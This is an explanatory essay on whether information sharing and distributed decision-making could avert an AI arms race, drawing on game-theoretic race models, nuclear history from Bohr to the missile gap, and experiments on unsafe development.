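# Can shared knowledge and distributed decision-making prevent a nuclear-style arms race in AI?

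## The nuclear arms race and what is proposed for AI

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds or develops faster because the other does, leaving both less safe. The standard example is the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Researchers and officials now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) could produce a similar competition, chiefly between the United States and China and among the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. One proposal to prevent this is for rivals to share knowledge about AI and to spread decisions about it across governments, companies and nonprofit organisations.

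"Shared knowledge" and "distributed decision-making" are both vague. Sharing knowledge could mean telling a rival how far one's research has got, or publishing the finished model for anyone to use. Whether either would slow a race depends partly on the kind of race.

### Two kinds of race

Game theorists describe a race by listing what each side gets from every combination of choices. In the tables below, rivals A and B each choose either to restrain their development or to race. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, with higher numbers meaning better outcomes. The numbers are illustrative.

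The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by showing restraint and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had shown restraint.

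The second table is a stag hunt, named after a story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while any one of them can catch a hare alone:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here each side's best choice is to restrain if its rival restrains and to race if its rival races. A's choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B restraining. Restraint gives A an expected payoff of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2*p* for restraint and 2 + 2*p* for racing, so racing is better at every value of *p*.

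Credible information about a rival's intentions can be enough to stop the race if it is a stag hunt, but not if it is a prisoner's dilemma, where a side that knows its rival will hold back still does better by racing. In that case, the proposal would have to change the payoffs, for example by adding a penalty for breaking an agreement.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. They start from assumptions that might lead the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally and put survival first. They argue that the same assumptions make the race very dangerous, since it would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI,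 and of undermining liberal democracy. If so, even the winner might be worse off than under mutual restraint. But the argument depends on what the people in charge believe. A government that expects to win quickly and keep its system under control is playing the first game, whatever its rival thinks.

A third possibility is that neither side sees a dilemma. In the game from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player receives 2 per round when both develop unsafely and only 1 when both develop safely. Both players would therefore rather race together than hold back together, an ordering game theorists call Deadlock. A private risk that builds up over the rounds turns the game into a dilemma. Before accounting for that risk, the total payoff is 68 for mutual unsafe play and 59 for mutual safe play, so mutual safety becomes better once the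 maximum risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13 percent. Two rivals who believe the risk is well below such a threshold have no reason to want an agreement.

Real competition in AI probably involves several of these games at once. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the contributors define the race differently, and the editors cite a separate analysis that counts five races between the United States and China alone.

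### The nuclear race from 1938 to 2026

In Berlin in December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons seemed to turn into much lighter elements. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result as the splitting, or fission, of the uranium nucleus, and the first findings appeared in print in January 1939. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, the large research programme that followed got its money and staff only because of the fear that Nazi Germany might build an atomic bomb.

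The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in 1945. Vermeer (2024) recounts in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that some American policymakers expected to keep their monopoly indefinitely. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. By then, the Baruch Plan, an American plan for international control, had failed, and the United States had about 200 weapons. By 1953, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), both countries had hydrogen bombs roughly 1,000 times more powerful than the first fission weapons.

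The American stockpile peaked in 1967 at 31,255 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it passed 40,700. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, estimate the world total that year at about 70,300 and note that most of the reduction since then took place in the 1990s. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013*, calculated that states had built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, about 97 percent of them in the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia.

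Nuclear weapons spread to fewer countries than many people had feared. President Kennedy thought that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten that have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. The other nine are listed below, with warhead estimates from Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The totals include retired warheads not yet dismantled.

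| State | First test | Warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 |
| Israel | no date listed | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 |
| **Total** | | **12,187** |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The number available for military use rose by roughly 130 during 2025, to about 9,745. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes China's arsenal as the fastest-growing in the world. The nuclear arms race slowed sharply for a time but now shows signs of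 starting again.

### What sharing and distributing can mean

Sharing knowledge covers at least four mechanisms, and they act on a race in different ways.

The most modest proposal is to tell a rival how far along one is and what dangers one has found, without sharing any technology. In a stag hunt, this information can make each side think the other is more likely to hold back. It can also persuade a rival that racing is more dangerous than it had assumed, which may turn a Deadlock into a game where both sides want an agreement.

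A proposal that goes further is to share safety methods, which are tests, safeguards and techniques for keeping an AI system under its operators' control. This is meant to make an accident less likely even if the race continues. However, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase total risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

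In a technology-for-restraint bargain, the actor with the most advanced technology (the leader) shares some of it, and a rival that is behind (the laggard) gives up pursuing the most dangerous kind. The nuclear precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The bargain changes the payoffs directly by making restraint worth more to the laggard.

Open publication carries no such condition. When a developer releases an open-weight model, its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are available for anyone with the hardware to run. The release reaches every rival, including those that have promised nothing, and the developer cannot take it back. It also weakens the bargain just described, since a leader has little to trade if it gives the same technology away. Publication may narrow the capability gap, the distance between the laggard's technology and the leader's,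 but it is not clear that this would make the race safer. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

Distributing decisions can mean setting up a joint authority that must consent to any dangerous step, or having independent decision-makers who can each take that step without anyone else's consent. If five governments can each veto the training of a very powerful model, adding a sixth with a veto creates one more party that can stop the training, but if five companies can each train the model on their own, adding a sixth creates one more party that can go ahead. Someone who calls for "spreading decisions over governments, companies and nonprofits" could mean either arrangement, and a policy that suits one may defeat the other.

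### Who decides about frontier AI

As of October 2026, AI development is much closer to having independent decision-makers than a joint authority. Private companies decide when to train a frontier model, how to test it and whether to release it. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. None of them needs the agreement of its competitors or the approval of an international body to take any of these steps.

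Governments mostly influence the conditions in which the companies work. The United States has used export controls to limit other countries' access to the hardware needed for frontier models, a policy that Vermeer links to keeping the American advantage. The European Union's AI Act borrows from product safety law. The American and Chinese governments also treat AI as part of a wider strategic rivalry, which gives each a reason not to slow its own companies down. Since September 2026 the US government has used "superintelligence", or "SI", for advanced AI in general, so an official statement about it does not necessarily concern a system that exceeds human ability. Nonprofit organisations do research, run tests and campaign, but they have little direct say over what the large companies build.

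### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. She found that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an "arms race", mainly because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Many prefer "technology race" and keep "arms race" for military applications of AI. The definition at the start of this section is broader because it concerns how rivals behave. It can apply to a mostly civilian technology, but only where the competition leaves both sides less safe.

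AI's general-purpose use also complicates inspection. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear technology has observable infrastructure and a narrow range of uses, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. An inspector checking a country's military AI would therefore have to look into its economic secrets as well.

Governments took control of nuclear technology early, so a treaty between them could bind the people building the bombs. But private industry dominates AI, so governments that agreed on a limit would still have to impose it on companies that profit from developing AI faster.

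AI also consists largely of software, which is easy to copy. A stolen or published model needs only computers to run, whereas stolen bomb designs are of limited use without enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to produce. Several works in Hatz's review add that AI changes much faster than nuclear technology did, and that no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima has produced a common view of the danger.

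Advanced chips are AI's closest parallel to uranium. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of them, and they come from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can in principle count them and restrict who gets them. Sastry and colleagues, whose work on this idea Hatz discusses, also point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear technology has no real equivalent to the release of a trained model's parameters. Chip controls can make new models harder to train, but they do much less to limit the use of a model that is already public.

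Hatz nonetheless thinks the comparison is useful in three ways, even if the technologies are not alike. It supplies concepts for analysing dangerous rivalries, such as deterrence and stability. It offers warnings about approaches that failed, or that succeeded for reasons absent in AI. And it makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, because statesmen once took equally ambitious ones seriously. This seems right, but the sample favours the comparison because Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case. Writers who found it unhelpful and looked elsewhere are mostly missing. There is also only one nuclear history, so we cannot test which policies made the difference.

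Vermeer suggests that an international system like the one for nuclear technology could suit AI if the AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored. Frontier training plausibly meets the second and third conditions today because it needs so many chips. Governments and companies still disagree about whether AI meets the first, and a dangerous model that ran on cheap hardware would not meet the other two.

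## Why competitors cut safety to stay ahead

A payoff table lets each side choose only restraint or racing. Real developers also choose how much care to take, and they may face several rivals at once. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model with both features, which later researchers have often extended or disputed.

### How the race works

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities fall at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

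After that, only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse a team considers a rival's success than its own. A team does not mind who wins if *e* = 0, but at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so it would rather win with a 1 percent chance of avoiding disaster than let a rival win safely.

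A government could come close to this, though it may sound extreme for a company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI rather than fall behind a rival.

The maximum capability μ determines how much cutting corners helps a team. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, that will rarely make up for a difference in capability. But if μ is 0.1, dropping every precaution outweighs any possible difference in capability, so the most reckless team wins.

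### What the leader does when everyone can see the gap

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the rival can overtake it only by cutting its own safety level below *s* − Δ. For example, if Δ is 0.2 and the leader's safety level is 0.7, the rival would have to drop below 0.5.

The rival then compares two payoffs. Overtaking gives it almost *s* − Δ, because it wins but runs the risk that comes with its lower safety level. Staying behind gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. It prefers to overtake when

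*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*,

which simplifies to *es* > Δ, or *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore cannot raise its safety level *s* above Δ/*e* without giving its rival a reason to overtake. It has no reason to go lower, since it is already winning and less safety would only make a disaster more likely. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*.

When the leader's margin (Δ) is 0.2 and enmity (*e*) is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60 percent. Doubling the leader's margin would have the same effect. The laggard never wins in this version of the model, but the leader still cuts safety because the laggard is close behind.

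When the capabilities of *n* teams fall at random between 0 and μ, the leader's margin over the second-place team averages μ/(*n* + 1). If *e* and μ are both 1, the leader's safety level equals its margin, so safety averages 1/(*n* + 1). The average risk of disaster is then *n*/(*n* + 1), or 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 83 percent for five.

These figures agree with the general formula in the paper. When μ is less than *e*, Armstrong and colleagues give the risk as 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)). When μ is *e* or more, they add the term (μ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)μ^*n*), because some leaders are then far enough ahead to be completely safe. When *e* and μ are both 1, this term is zero and the risk is *n*/(*n* + 1). Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate the formula and build on it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*.

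### Why more information can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also solve a version of the model in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut raises its expected payoff by *se*ε/μ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

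In the other version, each team knows only its own capability *x*. It chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the fewest precautions.

The table below applies the paper's formulas to μ = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
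| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lowest in every column when teams know nothing, because cutting safety then only slightly improves a team's odds. If everyone can see the gap between teams, a rival knows exactly how large a cut would put it in front, and the leader has to allow for that.

This weakens the case for sharing knowledge, but the model does not support secrecy in every case. Real developers know a good deal about their own capability, so disclosure to rivals is closer to a move from the table's middle row, where each team knows only its own capability, to the bottom row, where each knows both. At enmity 0.5, that move lowers the risk for two teams from 56 to 42 percent. At enmity 1, the maximum, it makes no difference in the table, but it raises the risk when capability matters more. With μ = 4, the risk for two teams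 at maximum enmity rises from about 8 percent to 23 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should share more knowledge when enmity and μ are both low, and keep it private otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Their result concerns only information about capability, since every team in their model already knows how dangerous its own choices are. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later examined the same kind of information in a model of international races.

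### How people behaved in an experimental race

The model assumes that teams calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied how people actually behave. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, who played in pairs.

Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe development each round. Safe development moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

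The winner could still lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk. That maximum was 10 percent for 97 participants, 60 percent for 105 and 90 percent for 136. Only the winner faced this risk, whereas the disaster in the Armstrong model also hurts the losers.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a participant's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.84).

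The researchers added the 10 percent group after people in the first wave did not behave as their original model predicted. Unsafe play was higher in that group, at 64 percent, about a third of a standard deviation above each of the other groups.

They then looked for what did predict Unsafe choices from the second round onwards. The estimates below come from their fullest regression.

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Odds of choosing Unsafe multiplied by | p-value |
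|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's last move was Unsafe | 0.607 | 1.8 | 0.002 |
| Player is one step further ahead | −0.296 | 0.74 | 0.048 |
| Player's first move was Unsafe | 0.217 | 1.2 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

The first row applies to players whose own last move was Safe and whose position in the race was average. The second applies when both players' last moves were Safe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weak. The effect of race position is barely statistically significant in this regression and is not significant (p = 0.113) in an otherwise identical one that leaves out the player's first move. The estimate also changes sign after a player's own Unsafe move, when being ahead is associated with slightly more Unsafe play.

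The link with the opponent's last move is stronger, and it appears in all versions of this regression that include that move. However, it shrinks to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in the preregistered regression. That regression accounts for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe than others, so some of the apparent copying may be a difference between pairs.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their central findings were exploratory and that the regressions do not show what caused what. The experiment makes it plausible that one developer's risk-taking encourages another's, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment with these predictions registered in advance.

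### Testing the assumptions

The model assumes that teams compete once for a single prize, that precautions always slow them down, and that they make no agreements with each other. Each assumption affects how far the model's results apply to AI.

In most markets, arriving first helps but doesn't decide who wins, because customers can switch to a later product. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies a race in which labs keep their safety effort fixed and choose how much computing power to use to make their models more capable. In the baseline case, three labs race through a dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 49 percent if being early counts half as much towards winning the prize, and to 12 percent if it doesn't count at all. The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures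 Project, and Gan does not offer it as an estimate of the real danger. But the comparison suggests that much of the risk depends on how decisive a small lead is.

Companies could also agree to shrink the prize. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the Armstrong model, in which every team promises to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes. If the teams value donated money as much as money they keep, promising half lowers the effective enmity from 1 to 0.5. With two teams, μ = 1 and all capabilities public, that would cut the risk from 67 to 42 percent.

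Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by agreeing to such a clause, especially when the race is most dangerous. But the winner has to keep its promise just when it has become extremely powerful, and by then it might be able to obstruct a court that tried to enforce the promise.

A race with many rounds gives each side a chance to respond to the other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. If their capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a shared disaster. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. At intermediate levels the firms may either race or hold back, and when the risk is high enough they hold back. High risk can therefore end a race with many rounds, whereas in the Armstrong model the teams race even when doing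 so makes disaster almost certain.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. This contrasts with the Armstrong result that ignorance is safer. The difference makes sense because restraint in a repeated game depends on noticing when the other side stops holding back, while a single round leaves no time to react. Competition between AI developers looks more like the repeated game, unless one of them expects the next advance to decide the competition permanently.

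The assumption that safety always slows development is also too strong. In *ai arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a commenter argued that developers may need at least some kinds of safety for their systems to work in the real world. For example, a company has commercial reasons to fix a model that ignores instructions. The Armstrong model still applies to precautions that delay a release without improving the product, and those may matter most for preventing rare disasters.

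Competition can also slow teams down. Nick Bostrom argued that rival teams would not share insights about controlling AI. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, points out that they would not share insights about building it either, so the net effect on safety is unclear. The Armstrong model leaves out this effect because, in the model, a team's capability does not depend on what it learns from others.

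Finally, the teams in the model cannot make binding agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues mention them as a way out. Gan calculates that if the labs were all bound by one rule on research spending, which they chose to maximise their joint payoff, development would take 69 months instead of 18 and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent. A voluntary promise to follow the same rule would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Restraint by one lab alone achieves much less. An agreement therefore needs enforcement, or terms that make restraint worthwhile, as in the bargain that Stafford and Trager propose between a leader and a laggard.

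### What happens when more developers join

The basic model is an argument against any plan that adds independent developers. With *e* and μ both 1, the risk rises from 67 percent with two teams to 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five. The increases get smaller because, when capabilities are public, the risk depends on the gap between the top two teams. An extra team that ends up far behind doesn't change the risk, but each one adds a chance that some team ends up close to the leader.

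As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3.0 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues still think that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to change the number of teams, and that dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

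Newer models reach a similar conclusion in different ways. In Gan's model, a lab that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the added danger, and this share shrinks as more labs join. Each new lab also gives it another competitor to take the prize from. With two labs, each will accept a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period, by at least 0.050. The threshold rises to 0.083 with three labs and 0.106 with four, while labs under a common rule would accept the same delay for a reduction of only 0.0025. The resulting chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five.

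These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the overall risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

In Gan's model, each new lab has its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In this model, as the number of firms grows, they spend more of the pool on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches AGI.

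There is less evidence for the opposite view. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) argues that safety work can have network effects. Shared investments are then worth more as more developers take part, which can make cooperation each developer's best choice. This would favour a larger group, but only if newcomers join the shared work.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play Fernández Domingos and Han's race game in groups of up to five and found no consistent effect of group size. The study is exploratory, and some models could reproduce the rules but did not keep track of the state of the game, so it is weak evidence of how companies would behave.

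Lower enmity could in principle make up for the extra competitors. With μ = 1 and all capabilities public, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face about the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1, roughly 67 percent. Expanding AI development from two teams to five would therefore have to halve the hostility between developers just to keep the risk the same. It might instead increase hostility, since larger groups find it harder to agree. Tomasik thinks that compromise among a dozen private developers could be impossible, and that even a race between governments might be preferable.

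This applies to newcomers that build frontier models and want to win. A nonprofit or government agency that can veto a training run does not count as another team in the Armstrong model, because it has no score of its own. A new competitor with different aims does not necessarily make things worse either. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer and consolidation among existing firms can each improve the outcome in some circumstances.

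## Knowing where the rival stands and how great the danger is

Armstrong and colleagues found that developers may take more risks when they can see how close their rivals are. By contrast, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued in 1944, a year before the first nuclear test, that countries could avoid a nuclear arms race only if each could see what the others were doing.

### Bohr's case for an open world

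Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British scientists working on the American atomic bomb. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes parts of his wartime memoranda. In the first, written for President Roosevelt in July 1944, he argued that a lead in nuclear weapons would be temporary, while the danger from competing over them could be permanent. He soon added that bomb material would become easy enough for any large industrial country to produce. He thought the usual methods of arms control would not prevent a race prepared in secret, so states would have to exchange scientific information and open their industrial and military projects to each other.

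Bohr also thought timing was important. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it, according to *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006). An early offer could seem like friendly advice, but the same offer from a country with a finished weapon would look like coercion.

Bohr's meeting with Winston Churchill in May 1944 went badly. Churchill was busy preparing the Normandy landings and seems not to have let him explain himself fully. Roosevelt was much more encouraging in August. But when he and Churchill met in September, they rejected the suggestion of informing the world, according to the note reproduced in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill wrote to an adviser that Bohr was "very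 near the edge of mortal crimes".

Aaserud traces their suspicion mainly to a letter Bohr received from the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza, though Bohr had answered it with the help of the British Secret Service. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, wrote in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that he and the head of the bomb project saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet.

In 1944 Bohr treated openness as one part of an agreement on control. After talks at the United Nations failed, he decided that it had to come first, because states that distrusted each other would never agree on control. In 1948 he urged the American government to offer full openness if others did the same. He argued that even a refusal would help, because the country that refused would find its position hard to defend. He admitted that openness would require bigger changes from countries that had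 developed in seclusion, which presumably meant the Soviet Union. This is a serious problem for his plan, because a closed state gives up more than an open one when both disclose everything.

No government tried Bohr's plan when the nuclear arms race was beginning, but the Soviet Union tried something similar near the end of the race. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), Frank von Hippel describes how the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped open his country's nuclear weapons and missile defence programmes to outside scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. Von Hippel thinks this made it easier to end the arms race. However, Velikhov was advising Mikhail Gorbachev, who already wanted arms control. The episode is therefore good evidence that openness helps governments that want to stop racing, but weaker evidence that it can persuade other governments to stop.

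### Two races against a misjudged rival

The American bomb project began as a race against Germany. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and never built a large industrial programme. The Allies didn't know this, and sent a mission called Alsos into Europe to find out how far Germany had got. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.

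Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes the remark from a 1947 issue of *Newsweek*. But the project carried on after the Allies learned the truth, and the United States tested the bomb eight months after Goudsmit's finding. Roosevelt and Churchill had already discussed using it against Japan and agreed to continue developing the technology after Japan's defeat. Accurate information in 1942 might have changed the project, but by late 1944 its leaders had other reasons to finish it.

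The second mistake concerned intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, date American fears of falling behind to 1957, when the Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but later acknowledged that this was a bluff.

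In 1960, American agencies disagreed widely about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists their forecasts. Photographs from the Corona reconnaissance satellites then helped to resolve the disagreement, and in September 1961 the intelligence estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) sharply reduced the figure. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the actual number at four.

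| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 |
| Intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Number given by Emery-Xu and colleagues | 4 |

The United States had about 40 such missiles by then, so the gap was in its favour. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the rapid American build-up to the mistaken estimates. But the American arsenal grew from about 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 in 1965, so most of the growth came after the correction. The government may have committed to some of those missiles earlier, but it did not cancel the build-up when the reason for it disappeared.

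In both cases the rival was weaker than feared, so better information would have been reassuring. But sometimes a rival is further ahead than expected. Before 1949, American officials generally thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to have a bomb before 1953, and better information would have shown them that it was closer than that.

### When it helps to know a rival's capability

Emery-Xu and colleagues study both possibilities by adding luck to a two-state version of the Armstrong model, so the state with the higher score (capability minus safety level) no longer always wins. If a state's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is

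1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. The race is a coin toss at *m* = 0. As *m* grows, the result approaches that of the Armstrong model.

Suppose two states learn that they are equally capable, and both choose safety level *s*. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, where *e* is enmity, so the expected gain from the cut is *esm*ε/4. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if that state wins, which happens half the time, so the expected loss is ε/2. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = 2/(*em*). If that figure is above 1, both choose complete safety.

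The table applies this to two equal states with maximum enmity (*e* = 1).

| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.2 | Safety level of equal rivals | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 77% | 0.33 | 67% |
| 20 | 98% | 0.1 | 90% |

Learning that the rival is far ahead or behind is less dangerous. With *m* = 6, the risk falls from 67 percent for equal states to 52 percent if one is ahead by 0.5 in capability, and to 19 percent if it is ahead by 1. The state that is behind still takes large risks, but it is less likely to win, and the leader can take more precautions.

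Disclosure therefore raises the risk for some pairs of rivals and lowers it for others, and its average effect depends on decisiveness. When a small lead has little effect on who wins, equal states gain little by cutting corners, so public information is safer than each state knowing only its own capability. Public information is more dangerous when a small lead matters a great deal and enmity is high. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at *m* = 6. At that level, a state that drops every precaution against an equal but completely safe rival has a 99.8 percent chance of winning, so disclosure can be the safer policy even when cutting corners helps a good deal.

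As in the Armstrong model, it is safer still if states don't know even their own capability, though real states usually do.

Risk also rises if the loser's precautions matter, for example because both sides run dangerous tests before either wins. Each state then carries the full burden of its own precautions, but its rival's carelessness can still cause a disaster. With maximum enmity and no information about capabilities, giving both sides equal influence over the outcome can halve the safety level they choose.

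Decisiveness can change as a technology develops. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a given effort would achieve. Scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed and the United States was secretly spending heavily on a bomb. If AI follows the same course, disclosure would be safest early, which is also when Bohr thought a rival would be most likely to trust it.

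The paper's other historical cases fit the model only loosely. The launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was slightly behind, and President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme higher priority. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their argument, and did not measure decisiveness or how much safety each side gave up.

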